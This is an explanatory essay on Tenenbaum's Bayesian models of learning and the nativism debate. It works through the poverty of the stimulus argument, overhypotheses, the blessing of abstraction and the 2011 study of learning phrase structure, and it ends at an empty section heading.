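# Joshua Tenenbaum on nativism, learnability and the poverty of the stimulus

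## The poverty of the stimulus argument and Tenenbaum's place between nativism and empiricism

Joshua Tenenbaum is a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who builds mathematical models of how people learn a great deal from little evidence. He holds that this requires strong prior constraints on what to conclude, but that people can learn many of those constraints.

That position bears on the old dispute between nativism and empiricism. Nativism is the view that important knowledge, or constraints on what people learn, are innate. Empiricism is the view that knowledge comes from experience through general learning abilities. According to Cain's encyclopedia entry, *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, Plato leaned toward nativism and Aristotle opposed him, and in recent decades the dispute has been most prominent over language. Both sides accept that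 the mind has some innate structure, since something has to explain why humans learn to talk and rocks don't, as Laurence and Margolis (2001) point out in *The Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. On their account, the two sides disagree about how much structure is innate and what kind it is. Empiricists posit a little, most of it general-purpose, while nativists posit a lot, much of it specific to particular subjects.

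The best-known nativist argument about language, the poverty of the stimulus, is that children know more about their language than they could learn from the speech they hear, so some of that knowledge is innate. The linguist Noam Chomsky made it famous with an example about English questions, and Tenenbaum's work on the argument starts from the same example.

### Chomsky's example

English speakers turn "The boy is smiling" into "Is the boy smiling?" by putting the auxiliary verb first, a pattern known as auxiliary fronting. A child who hears many such pairs could sum them up with a linear rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence to the front, or with a rule about phrases that moves the auxiliary of the main clause to the front. A short sentence has only one auxiliary, so both rules move the same word, and the child can't work out which rule is right from short questions alone,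 however many there are.

The two rules give different results for "The boy who is smiling is happy." Here the first "is" belongs to "who is smiling", a clause inside the subject. The linear rule produces "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" The phrase-based rule produces "Is the boy who is smiling happy?", which is the only one of the two that English speakers accept. To apply the phrase-based rule, a child has to treat "the boy who is smiling" as a single unit, which requires knowing that sentences have hierarchical structure, with phrases nested within phrases.

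Simplicity doesn't obviously favor the phrase-based rule, because that rule assumes units that nobody can see or hear, while the linear rule mentions only words and their order. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, list several other rules that fit simple questions, including "front the last auxiliary" and "front the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number". A child who ignores all of these must have some inductive bias, meaning whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data.

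In 1980, Chomsky proposed that the bias is a limit on what the language faculty can represent. People easily think in terms of "leftmost" when they look at a row of objects, but he suggested that the mental notation for grammar cannot express it, so learners never consider the linear rule.

### The step from "necessary" to "innate"

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2010), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, a paper that the journal *Cognition* printed in 2011, restate the argument so as to separate two levels of knowledge:

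1. Children show a behaviour B. (They ask "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" and avoid the wrong version.)
2. To produce B, they must have grasped a generalization G. (This is the phrase-based rule.)
3. Nobody could reasonably infer G from the data D that children receive.
4. So children need some more abstract knowledge T, which makes some generalizations possible or likely and others not. (In this case, T is the knowledge that grammatical rules apply to phrases.)

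The conclusion is that T is necessary. To show that T is also innate, the argument needs the further premise that children could not learn T, or could not learn it before they know G. Timing matters because a principle that children worked out only after mastering the specific rules would come too late to help them learn those rules.

The four steps also don't show that T is specific to language. The constraint might come from limits on memory or general habits of learning. Pearl adds in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears* that a child may bring to one learning problem something they learned earlier from other data. That earlier learning must ultimately depend on something innate, since kittens also hear speech and never learn to talk, but what is innate may have little to do with grammar.

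Tenenbaum challenges the further premise in his own work, with models in which a learner acquires the constraint as well as the rule. Most other critics have challenged the first three premises.

### How the premises hold up

The main evidence for the first premise comes from Crain and Nakayama's *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation* (1987). They had thirty children, aged three years two months to five years eleven months, put questions to a doll of the *Star Wars* character Jabba the Hutt. An experimenter would say, "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy," and the child had to turn this into a question. Each child asked six questions. None of them said "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", and Crain and Nakayama concluded that children unerringly choose rules based on structure.

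"Unerringly" is too strong. Children often double the auxiliary, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" This error is hard to interpret because both auxiliaries are "is", so nobody can tell which one the child copied to the front. In *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008) tested six- and seven-year-olds with other auxiliaries. The children sometimes made the supposedly impossible mistake, with questions like "Can the boy who run fast can jump high?", and got only about 65% of complex questions right. In *Teaching the unlearnable*, Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery (2020) tested younger children, aged four to six. A control group that had practised only simple questions and simple noun phrases formed 40% of complex questions correctly and doubled the auxiliary in 28%. So children mostly avoid the linear error, which still needs explaining,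 but they are capable of making it.

The second premise is that the behaviour requires the rule. The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested one alternative explanation to Crain and Nakayama. Relative clauses usually carry background information (a speaker who says "the boy who is smiling" assumes there is such a boy), and children might avoid moving words out of such clauses. This habit would give the right answer on every sentence in the study.

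A more popular alternative appeals to the statistics of word sequences. In 2001 John Lewis and Jeffrey Elman trained a neural network on sentences from a small artificial grammar that included no complex questions. The network assigned higher probability to correct complex questions than to similar incorrect strings. In 2005 Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen got a comparable result from real speech to children, using models based only on how often two- and three-word sequences occur. Given a correct and an incorrect complex question, such a model picks the more probable one, and it classified 96% of the test sentences correctly.

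The scoring method is a reason for caution. "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" contains the pair "who smiling", which English speakers almost never say, so a model can reject the sentence without representing main clauses. Xuân-Nga Kam and colleagues published a critique of the result in 2008. Still, the 96% result somewhat weakens the nativist case, because if word pairs are enough to choose between these two questions, choosing correctly is weak evidence that a child has the phrase-based rule.

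Perfors and colleagues object to these models for a different reason. Nativists assume that adult speakers represent phrases and ask where that knowledge comes from, and a model without phrases doesn't answer that question. Such a network scores well, but it is also hard to say what it has learned about structure. The first complaint doesn't apply equally to all network models. Fitz and Chang's (2017) model starts from a structured representation of the speaker's meaning. It learned to produce complex questions without receiving any examples of them, and while learning it made errors about as often as children do, including doubled auxiliaries. Getting structure from meaning is a different reply to the nativist from saying that no structure is needed.

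The most careful counts concern the third premise, which is about the data. Chomsky suggested in 1971 that a person might go through life without hearing a decisive example. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, asked whether linguists had ever established claims like this. They found five decisive examples among the first 500 questions they checked in the *Wall Street Journal*, and three more in one recorded session with a young girl called Nina.

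Children don't learn to talk from the *Wall Street Journal*, and Legate and Yang found that the session from Nina's records was the richest of the 56. Across all 56, they counted 14 decisive examples in 20,651 questions (0.068%), and in the records of another child, Adam, they counted 4 in 8,889 (0.045%). Perfors and colleagues cite these percentages as shares of all sentences, which makes the examples sound more common than they were. All 18 were questions like "Where's the other dolly that was in here?", in which the speaker moves the main-clause "is" to the front and leaves "was" in place. Neither child's records contained a yes/no question like Chomsky's example. Ambridge and colleagues cite a search of about three million utterances to children that found one.

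To judge whether decisive questions are too rare, Legate and Yang compared them with the evidence for something else that children learn at about the same age, that English sentences need a subject. On a standard analysis, that evidence comes from sentences with a dummy "there", such as "There is a cat", which made up about 1.2% of a sample of adult sentences to children. Decisive questions made up 0.03% of all the sentences in Nina's records, a fortieth of that share, so Legate and Yang concluded that the premise stands.

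The counts are convincing, but the standard they are compared with is less convincing because it assumes that children learn each rule from sentences that bear directly on it. A child has to learn a whole grammar at once, and thousands of sentences that aren't questions may still favour a grammar built from phrases. Perfors and colleagues call this indirect evidence, and they tested whether ordinary speech to children contains enough of it to establish phrase structure in general.

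### Two questions instead of one

Disputes about this argument tend to conflate two questions. One is whether knowledge of language has explicit structure, such as grammars and phrases. The other is whether the bias that produces this knowledge is language-specific or domain-general, meaning that it serves many kinds of learning. Perfors and colleagues separate the two questions in a diagram with two axes, roughly as follows.

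| | Language-specific bias | Domain-general bias |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit structure** | Chomsky and most nativist linguists | Tenenbaum, with Perfors and colleagues |
| **No explicit structure** | Little explored | Connectionists such as Elman |

Chomsky combines structured grammars with a learning bias specific to language. Connectionists take the opposite position on both points, modeling the mind as a network of simple linked units and expecting language to emerge from general learning. For decades, most of the debate was between these two positions, so evidence that people represent phrases looked like evidence for innate grammar, and the success of a general learning method looked like evidence against phrases. Neither inference is sound. Tenenbaum combines structured grammars with general learning. One reason to think this combination is plausible is that people use nested structure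 well outside language, in family trees, company hierarchies and plans with sub-plans.

The diagram puts "innate" and "learned" in parentheses beside "language-specific" and "domain-general" because writers often treat the two contrasts as one. But a capacity can be both innate and general, as memory is, and knowledge that concerns only language can be learned, as Tenenbaum and his co-authors propose for phrase structure. Pearl therefore distinguishes "linguistic" from "non-linguistic" nativism, and observes that many people who call themselves empiricists are non-linguistic nativists. Perfors and colleagues are too, at least about phrase structure, since they grant the learner an innate ability to represent nested phrases. They don't extend their claim to every feature of language.

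Linguistic nativists have less to prove than their opponents. Nativism is true if children need even one piece of innate knowledge that is specific to language, whereas its opponents have to explain how children learn every construction in every language without any. A model of a single principle can show that one famous argument for nativism fails, but it can't settle the debate.

### How a Bayesian learner chooses

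The general learning method in Tenenbaum's models is Bayesian inference, a way of revising degrees of belief as evidence comes in. It uses three quantities. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the data. The likelihood is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after the data. Bayes' rule connects them, for a hypothesis h and data d:

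P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ [the sum of P(d | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′]

The denominator makes the posteriors add up to one, so belief that goes to one hypothesis has to come from the others.

Perfors, in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, illustrates the rule with jellybeans. Bag A holds one black, one red and two yellow. Bag B holds two, both yellow. A friend who likes the bags equally picks one out of sight and draws a yellow jellybean. The prior for each bag is 0.5. The likelihood of a yellow draw is 0.5 from bag A and 1 from bag B. The posterior for bag B is therefore

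(1 × 0.5) ÷ (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.667.

Suppose the friend puts the jellybean back and draws twice more from the same bag, and gets yellow both times. The likelihood of three yellows from bag A is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, and the posterior for bag B rises to 0.889.

Bag A could still have produced the three yellows, but that would be a bit of a coincidence, and each further yellow would make it a bigger one. The calculation favours the hypothesis that makes the more specific prediction, as long as that prediction keeps coming true.

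How a learner chooses between hypotheses affects what the poverty of the stimulus can prove. A learner who can only reject hypotheses that the data contradict cannot choose between two rules that both fit, so it can be sure of reaching the right rule only if it never considers the wrong one. That is roughly Chomsky's solution. A Bayesian learner can consider both rules and still come to prefer one, because hypotheses that fit the same data can differ in how probable they make those data and in how probable they were to begin with.

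The learner does need a list of possible hypotheses, though, and someone might object that including the right answer makes it innate. Perfors replies that every possible learner has a list in this sense. An English typewriter with endless paper could produce *The Tempest* but not a poem in Russian, yet nobody would say that *The Tempest* is already in the machine. If a learner could add new hypotheses to the list, the process it used would fix in advance which ones it could add. A space of possible hypotheses is therefore common ground between nativists and empiricists, and Perfors regards Bayesian models as neither strongly nativist nor strongly empiricist. These models force the modeller to write down what the learner starts with, including the priors, where a bias toward one kind of grammar would appear as a number.

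## Overhypotheses and the blessing of abstraction: how constraints on learning can be learned

Tenenbaum argues that a learner can infer much of a Bayesian model's prior from the same data as its other conclusions. If the modeller always had to supply the prior, the model would only restate the nativist's innate constraint as a prior. The simplest demonstration that a prior can be learned uses bags of marbles.

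In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described someone who empties several bags from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. They then draw a single black marble from a new bag. One marble is normally poor evidence about a bag, but most people would now bet that the rest are black too, because they believe that every bag in the stack holds a single colour. Goodman called this kind of belief an overhypothesis. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) uses the word more broadly, for any abstract knowledge that determines which more specific hypotheses a learner considers. The principle that grammatical rules apply to phrases would count as an overhypothesis in this sense.

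### The marble model

Kemp and colleagues turned the example into a hierarchical Bayesian model, which infers specific facts and the general principles behind them together. ("Hierarchical" refers here to levels of knowledge and has nothing to do with phrases inside sentences.) With two colours, the levels run as follows from the bottom up:

- The draws are the only data, for instance five marbles from bag 7, four of them black.
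- Each bag has its own mix of colours, θ. If 60% of the marbles in bag 7 are black, its θ is 0.6 black and 0.4 white. The learner never sees θ and has to estimate it.
- The overhypothesis consists of two numbers, α and β. β is the share of black marbles across the whole stack. α measures how closely individual bags follow that overall mix. If α is small, nearly every bag is almost all black or almost all white, and if it is large, every bag is a mixture much like the stack as a whole.
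- At the top are the starting assumptions about α and β. All values of β are equally likely, and α has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which amounts to a weak expectation that bags are fairly uniform.

The modeller supplies the top level and the rules by which each level generates the one below. The learner works out the rest.

One way to understand α is as a number of imaginary marbles. Before drawing from a new bag, the learner behaves as if it had already drawn α marbles from it, αβ of them black. One real black marble brings the black count to 1 + αβ and the total to 1 + α, so the probability that the next marble is black is

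(1 + αβ) ÷ (1 + α).

Suppose half the marbles in the stack are black, so that β is 0.5. The probability is 0.95 if α is 0.1, 0.75 if α is 1, and 0.55 if α is 10. A single marble therefore almost settles the question when the bags are uniform but provides little evidence when they are mixed.

The learner infers α by Bayes' rule. Two marbles of the same colour from one bag are more probable if α is small, so each matching pair shifts belief toward small values and each mixed pair toward larger ones. Kemp and colleagues gave the model 20 draws from each of 20 bags, half of them all black and half all white. After one black marble from a new bag, it predicted that 99% of that bag would be black. A conventional Bayesian model, with α and β fixed at their average starting values, predicted 75%. It would have predicted the same after any number of earlier bags, because nothing it learned about one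 bag carried over to another.

The advantage depends on how the evidence is spread. With 64 draws, the model learns more about whether bags are uniform from two draws from each of 32 bags than from 32 draws from each of two. If β is fixed at 0.5, a matching pair is 1.27 times as probable under α = 0.1 as under α = 1 (0.95 against 0.75), so 32 such pairs give odds of about 2,200 to 1 in favour of the smaller value. But once a bag has produced nine black marbles, it is evidently mostly black, and a tenth black marble has a probability of at least 0.95 under either value, so drawing it hardly helps to choose between them. Thirty-two matching draws from each of two bags therefore give odds of only about 17 to 1. One draw from each of 64 bags would give no information about uniformity, because no bag would have two marbles to compare.

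A learner can even know more about bags in general than about any bag in particular. Kemp and colleagues simulated drawing one pair from each of 32 bags. Of these pairs, 22 were mixed, five were all black and five were all white. The model assigned a fairly high probability to bags in this stack being mixtures, but its estimate of what was in any one bag remained uncertain.

### The shape bias

By about 24 months, children who hear a name for a new object extend it to things of the same shape more readily than to things of the same colour or texture. This shape bias is an overhypothesis about names, the expectation that whatever a "zup" is, other zups probably have its shape. In 2002, the psychologist Linda Smith and her colleagues provided good evidence that children learn this bias. They taught 17-month-olds four made-up categories, each with two objects that shared a name and a shape but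 differed in size, colour and texture.

After eight weeks of training, the children saw an object from one of the four categories and chose which of three others belonged with it. One matched it in shape, one in colour and one in texture, so a child who guessed would choose the shape match 33% of the time. The children chose it 88% of the time, and 66% in a replication. When the object came from a category that was new to them, they chose the shape match 70% of the time, and 65% in the replication. Children don't normally pass this harder test at 19 months. The trained children also learned more names for ordinary objects over the eight weeks.

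Kemp and colleagues gave their model the same eight objects. It too favoured the shape match in both tests, slightly more strongly for the familiar categories. To handle new shapes, the model has to allow for values that were not in its earlier data, just as someone who believes that each bag holds marbles of one colour can draw their first green marble and expect more green from that bag. The model also has to classify a new shape as a shape and a new colour as a colour, so that ability is built in.

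One result from Smith's second experiment doesn't fit the model. Some children had the same training without the names, with the experimenter saying only "here is one, here is another". They still matched by shape within the trained categories but did not extend the bias to new ones. The model gives names no special role, so it predicts that they should have, provided they understood which objects belonged together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children might not have understood this, and that an experimenter could check by saying that two objects are the same kind of thing without naming them. That is a fair proposal, but until somebody tries it, the result counts against the model and in favour of the view that the shape bias is partly about language.

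Children also have to apply the shape bias selectively, since a heap of sand is still sand when its shape changes. An extended version of the model sorts categories into kinds, each with its own α and β, without the number of kinds being set in advance. It learned to match solids by shape and non-solids by material from two categories of solid objects and two of substances, with two examples of each category. Children seem to learn the two biases less equally. When Larissa Samuelson tried to teach one group an early shape bias and another an early material bias, only the first group learned its bias.

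### The blessing of abstraction

In *Learning a Theory of Causality*, Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010) asked whether a learner could acquire something much more general than knowledge about bags or zups, namely the idea of a cause. (This is Noah Goodman, a cognitive scientist, not the philosopher Nelson Goodman.) Many researchers had assumed that the idea of a cause is innate, because infants would need it so early.

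They modelled the part of the idea that concerns interventions, such as flipping a switch to see whether a light comes on. On the standard account, nothing inside a causal system causes an intervention, and each intervention directly affects only one thing. The learner observed many small systems, each with four variables that were on or off in every trial. One variable in each system was an intervention. There were also two perceptual features, one that always marked interventions, as a feeling of acting oneself might, and one that was irrelevant, like whether an event happened in the morning.

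Goodman and colleagues wrote eleven possible laws in logical notation, including right ones such as "interventions have no causes within the system" and wrong ones such as "a direct link joins every pair of variables". Combinations of up to five laws gave 691 workable theories, all equally probable at the start. The learner had to find the right theory while also working out which of 543 possible causal structures each system had.

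With 50 systems, the learner ranked the correct theory highest after fewer than 30 trials per system in most runs, usually before it had identified most of the individual structures. By about 60 trials per system, it identified the structures as well as a learner that had started with the correct theory. Goodman and colleagues call this effect the blessing of abstraction, meaning that a learner can acquire a general principle at least as fast as the specific facts it governs. Having many systems helps for the same reason that having many bags does. Every system provides evidence about the theory, but only a system's own trials bear directly on its structure.

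The effect depended on the number of systems and on the perceptual features. With only five systems, learning was very slow even when the total number of trials was the same. With 500 systems, it caught up with the other conditions after three trials in each system. Learning was also extremely slow when neither perceptual feature helped to pick out interventions. But a feature that marked only half of the interventions was about as useful as one that marked them all, and so were two features that each marked a quarter.

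Gershman argues in *On the blessing of abstraction* that two opposing effects determine whether people learn a general principle faster than facts about specific cases. Learning the principle draws on more data, because it combines information from many cases. But the data are more informative about the individual cases, because less chance variation separates the cases from the data. If the cases are widely dispersed around the principle, the first effect weakens and people should learn the principle more slowly than the facts. Gershman varied this dispersion in an experiment and produced both fast and slow learning of abstract knowledge with the same task.

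If learners can acquire abstract knowledge before the relevant details, its very early appearance is much weaker evidence of innateness than researchers often take it to be. In that case, nativists also can no longer assume that children would learn a constraint on grammar too late for it to help them learn the rules.

Goodman and colleagues studied an ideal learner, a model that draws the best inference from its data and ignores limits of memory and search. Their model checked every theory against every structure, using data generated by the correct theory. They showed that the evidence is sufficient for learning about causes in this way, but left open whether infants could use it and whether they do learn this way.

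The need for many systems also matters for language, because a child who hears one or two languages is poorly placed to learn what all languages have in common. But the child hears thousands of sentences and can pool them to learn a principle that runs through one language.

### Tests on infants, children, adults and monkeys

The youngest learners tested on a version of Goodman's marbles were nine months old. In *Induction, Overhypothesis, and the Origin of Abstract Knowledge*, Dewar and Xu (2010) showed them an experimenter pulling four objects from each of three boxes. Objects from the same box had the same shape but different colours. She then took a star from a fourth box, followed by either another star or an object of a different shape. Infants looked longer at the mismatch (14.3 seconds on average, against 11.3), which suggests that it surprised them. The difference disappeared when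 they saw her take the odd object from an earlier box where that shape belonged. A second experiment, in which objects from the same box shared a colour instead of a shape, gave a similar result (11.4 seconds against 8.7). The differences were about three seconds and the groups were small, but the effect appeared for both features, so infants of this age probably don't depend on an existing preference for shape.

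Felsche, Stevens and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for abstract representations in children but not capuchin monkeys*, describe their study as the first direct test of the Kemp model. They drew stickers from three containers for 80 children aged four and five. For half of the children, each container held one type of sticker in strips of various lengths. For the other half, each held various types in strips of one length. The researchers then drew a single animal sticker, which the children wanted, from one new container and a long strip of dull shapes from another. Each child chose which of these two containers the next, hidden item would come from. Children who had learned that containers are sorted by type should choose the one that gave the animal sticker, and those who had learned that they are sorted by size should choose the one that gave the long strip.

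Children in the type group chose the animal container 71% of the time, against 45% in the size group. The model predicts this difference, and a version that could not learn overhypotheses fitted the choices less well. But 45% is indistinguishable from guessing, so the results are clear evidence only that children learned the rule about type. Children may start out expecting things to be sorted by type, a bias the model lacks. Eleven capuchin monkeys did a similar task with food and chose at chance in both conditions.

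The evidence closest to the claim about speed comes from adults. In *Learning to learn categories*, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2009) gave 18 people sets of unfamiliar objects with eight features, four of which tended to go together within a category. Participants generalized to new categories about as well as to the ones in front of them, as the model did, though a study this small could have missed a modest difference. When they had to work out the categories themselves, their performance fell much further than the model's. They generalized well on the trials where they grouped the objects correctly, so the difficulty seems to lie in finding the categories, a search problem that an ideal learner doesn't face.

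### Is the answer built in?

The correct theory of causality was among the 691 from the start, which revives the objection that a learner's list of hypotheses already contains the answer. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a general version of this objection in the 1970s. He argued that if people acquire concepts by testing hypotheses, they must already have a concept to frame the hypothesis that contains it. Fodor concluded that most concepts with their own word must be innate, even "carburetor" and "grandmother".

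Perfors answers by separating two senses of having a hypothesis. A learner's latent hypothesis space contains everything the learner could ever represent. The explicit hypothesis space contains only what the learner has formulated so far and can compare, test or reason with. Learning means bringing a hypothesis from the latent space into the explicit one and evaluating it there. For example, people in the Middle Ages had brains that could represent carburetors, but nobody had the concept. On this view, Fodor is right that all concepts are innate in the latent sense, but this means only that brains can represent whatever they can represent.

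This answers Fodor's general puzzle, but it leaves open how much a given model builds in. Perfors suggests judging this by the size of the latent space and by how strongly the prior favours particular hypotheses within it. By those standards, the causality model builds in a fair amount. Its prior gives every theory the same probability, but there are only 691 theories, made from eleven laws that the researchers wrote with the right answer in mind. The model also doesn't explain how a child would formulate the right theory in the first place, although Goodman and colleagues point to later work in which a learner searches for theories by trial and error.

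The approach also risks a regress, because if a higher level explains each constraint, something has to explain the highest level. Kemp and colleagues concede that the modeller must supply the top level of every hierarchical model, and they "do not claim that overhypotheses can be generated out of thin air". They hope that each added level can be simpler and more general than the one below, until both sides would accept the top level as innate. The marble model comes fairly close, since its predictions barely change with different starting assumptions about α. They say it is not yet clear whether the same will be true of richer knowledge.

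### Minimal nativism

Goodman and colleagues call the resulting position "minimal nativism". They think that a powerful general ability to learn is innate, along with a rich mental language for stating theories about any subject. They also posit some weak aids for particular subjects. For causality, these would be simple perceptual detectors that respond to one's own actions or those of other agents. Such detectors might evolve easily, and the simulations suggest that an incomplete set of them would be enough.

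They compare their language of theories with universal grammar, the innate knowledge of grammar that Chomsky posits. Both provide a space of hypotheses and a prior over them. But universal grammar yields only grammars of possible human languages, while the language of theories could also express a theory of chemistry or of family relations.

This is still a good deal of innate structure. Colombo (2017), in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, argues that Bayesian models vindicate neither side, because the two sides disagree about what kind of structure is innate, and a Bayesian prior can be of any kind. Colombo's main example is the assumption that light comes from above, which people use to tell bumps from dents. Calling this assumption a prior doesn't settle where it came from. Chickens raised in cages lit from below still behave as if they had it, which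 suggests it is innate, but in one experiment human adults shifted the assumption sideways after touching objects whose shape implied light from the side.

Colombo also points out that connectionists proposed a very similar compromise some 25 years earlier, combining weak initial biases with a general learning method. In his view, Bayesian models add explicit assumptions. He is right that the Bayesian framework itself favors neither nativism nor empiricism, but individual models do support one side or the other on particular questions. The marble model implies that a child could manage without an innate shape bias, while the causality simulations imply that a child would struggle without some early way of noticing interventions.

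## Can a learner discover that sentences have phrase structure? The 2011 grammar study

In their 2011 study, Perfors and colleagues tested whether a Bayesian learner, given ordinary speech addressed to a child, would come to favor grammars with phrases simply because they describe that speech better. The learner can represent grammars with and without phrases and starts with no bias toward either kind. It scores whole grammars on all the sentences at once, so indirect evidence also affects which grammar it favors.

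### The model and the data

The model has three levels. At the top is a type of grammar, T. Below it is a specific grammar of that type, G, which is a list of rules with probabilities. At the bottom are the sentences, D. The posterior for a grammar and its type is

p(G, T | D) ∝ p(D | G) × p(G | T) × p(T)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". (The denominator of Bayes' rule is the same for every grammar, so it doesn't affect which one comes out ahead.)

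To leave out any innate bias toward phrase structure, Perfors and colleagues gave every type of grammar the same prior, p(T).

The next factor, p(G | T), is higher for simpler grammars. It is the probability of producing the grammar through a series of random choices: how many symbols to have, how many rules, how long each rule is and which symbols go in it. With 14 word classes and 14 symbols for phrases, for example, each symbol in a rule multiplies the probability by 1/28, which makes long grammars very improbable.

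The likelihood, p(D | G), measures how well the grammar G fits the data D. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of the rules that build it, summed over all the ways of building it. The probabilities of all the sentences a grammar allows add up to one, so a grammar that allows many sentences nobody says has less probability left for the ones people do say.

The data came from recordings of adults talking to Adam, one of the two children in Legate and Yang's counts, when he was between two years three months and five years two months old. Perfors and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "Eagles can fly" became noun, auxiliary, verb. They removed ungrammatical sentences and the hardest constructions, such as conjunctions and sentences in which a whole clause is the object of a verb ("I think he left"). The remaining 21,671 sentences followed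 2,336 distinct patterns, and the main analysis counts each pattern once.

They compared four kinds of grammar:

- The memorized list has one rule for each of the 2,336 types and allows nothing else.
- The one-state grammar lets any word class follow any other, so every string of words is a sentence.
- Regular grammars build sentences in one direction only. Each rule produces one word class and then at most one symbol that stands for the rest.
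- Context-free grammars can nest phrases anywhere, and they represent phrase structure in this study. The other three kinds are "linear".

A context-free grammar needs only one rule to add a prepositional phrase to a noun phrase, as in "the dog in the corner". A regular grammar can't treat the noun phrase as a single unit, so the most detailed one in the study needs seven rules, with separate ones for phrases that start with a pronoun, a noun, an adjective and so on.

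### The main comparison

Perfors and colleagues wrote two context-free grammars by hand and derived three regular ones from them. The scores below are natural logarithms, so the prior and likelihood are added instead of multiplied, and a total closer to zero is better.

| Grammar | Rules | Prior | Likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized list | 2,336 | −67,612 | −18,118 | −85,730 |
| One-state | 25 | −257 | −40,108 | −40,365 |
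| Regular, most detailed | 389 | −5,231 | −24,454 | −29,685 |
| Regular, medium | 169 | −2,083 | −25,696 | −27,779 |
| Regular, broadest | 117 | −1,390 | −27,123 | −28,513 |
| Context-free, smaller | 69 | −827 | −27,312 | −28,139 |
| Context-free, larger | 120 | −1,567 | −26,111 | −27,678 |

The larger context-free grammar has the best total, −1,567 − 26,111 = −27,678. The medium regular grammar comes second with −2,083 − 25,696 = −27,779. The gap of 101 makes the first e^101 times as probable as the second, or more than 10^43 times. The regular grammar fits the speech better, by 415, but the context-free grammar is simpler by 516.

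Those odds are less decisive than they sound because they compare two particular grammars and leave out the chance that a better regular grammar exists. The smaller context-free grammar loses to the medium regular one, so the result depends on finding the best grammar of each type. Perfors and colleagues therefore ran a search that started from the hand-written grammars, merged rules and kept any change that improved the total. The best context-free grammar's total rose to −27,000 and the best regular grammar's to −27,311, which widened the gap to 311. But the search had improved that regular grammar by 1,202, about four times the final gap, so a better search could conceivably reverse the order.

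There are two reasons to doubt that it would. A separate program that built regular grammars from scratch found nothing better than −28,414. Regular grammars also lose systematically, because they need more rules to fit the same sentences equally well. Any undiscovered improvements to the context-free grammars would strengthen the result. Even so, Perfors and colleagues call their conclusions preliminary.

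An earlier version of the study shows how much the choice of alternatives matters. In *Poverty of the Stimulus?* (2006), Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier compared only a memorized list, one regular grammar and one context-free grammar. They also gave equal probability to all the rules for expanding a given symbol, whereas the 2011 study estimated these probabilities from the speech. The context-free grammar led by 2,387 (−39,102 against −41,489). Its lead was far smaller in 2011, when it was compared with better regular grammars and the rule probabilities were more realistic.

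### How much speech does the learner need?

Linear grammars score best when there is very little data. Perfors and colleagues made smaller data sets from the most frequent sentence types. The smallest had only eight types, averaging 1.6 words, and the memorized list scored best because eight short patterns are easy to list. With 37 or 67 types, the one-state grammar scored best. It fits the data badly, but it is tiny and captures how common each word class is.

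A context-free grammar did best once the data included 268 sentence types. These included nested phrases and phrases of the same kind in different positions, such as a prepositional phrase attached to a subject in one sentence and to an object in another. A context-free grammar can reuse its rules for these, while a regular grammar often needs new ones. From the smallest data set to the largest, the smaller context-free grammar grew from 17 rules to 69, and the most detailed regular grammar grew from 17 to 389.

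Real conversation is more varied than a list of the most common patterns. On Adam's first recording, an hour of talk when he was two years and three months old, a context-free grammar already scored better than the best linear one (−2,187 against −2,433). The context-free grammars needed no new rules after the first 60% of the recordings. The regular grammars needed more rules at every stage.

Perfors and colleagues argue that a child who can already sort words into classes, and remember and analyse fairly complex sentences, needs little further speech to infer that language has phrase structure. Their answer to whether a child could work this out in a few hours is "Definitely not," because the child would need those abilities first. In the simulations, the learner identified the type of grammar well before it had learned all the rules, another case of the blessing of abstraction. The model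 didn't use that knowledge to learn the rules faster, though they argue that a child could.

A regular grammar can describe most of what adults say to toddlers with little difficulty. A linguist who had not seen the grammars marked the phrases in an hour of speech to another child, Eve. Perfors and colleagues compared the grammars' analyses with hers using an F-score, which combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases found. The winning grammar scored 90.0 out of 100, while a crude procedure that always nests each phrase at the right-hand end of the one before scored 87.1. The evidence for phrase structure therefore comes from a minority of sentences, but there are enough of them to decide the comparison.

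### A question the learner had never met

Adam's recordings include the statement "Eagles that are alive can fly" but no question like "Can eagles that are alive fly?" Both context-free grammars can parse this question anyway, by combining rules that they need for other sentences:

1. Simple questions such as "Can eagles fly?" supply a rule that a question can consist of an auxiliary, a noun phrase and a verb phrase without an auxiliary.
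2. Statements such as "Eagles that are alive can fly" supply a rule that a noun phrase can contain a relative clause.
3. Both rules use the same symbol for a noun phrase, so "eagles that are alive" can go wherever "eagles" can.

None of the regular grammars can do this. The most detailed one has a separate symbol for noun phrases with relative clauses, but its rules for what follows them come only from statements. Learning what follows them in questions would require the examples that Chomsky said were missing. The other two treat the sentence as a chain of words, and in this question the adjective "alive" comes directly before the verb "fly", a sequence that never occurs in the data.

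The context-free grammars also reject the ungrammatical question "Are eagles that alive can fly?" The regular grammars reject it too, which is a little surprising, since a learner without phrases is supposed to be the one at risk of this mistake. To generate the question, a grammar would need extra rules for relative clauses with a missing auxiliary. No sentence in the data uses such rules, so adding them would make the grammar more complex and worsen its fit.

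The model still handles questions imperfectly. It puts "can", "are" and "do" in a single class, so it cannot distinguish "Can eagles that are alive fly?" from "Are eagles that are alive fly?" Perfors and colleagues acknowledge that their grammars don't capture the English auxiliary system, and they treat the result about questions as a by-product of learning phrase structure.

### Counting every sentence reverses the result

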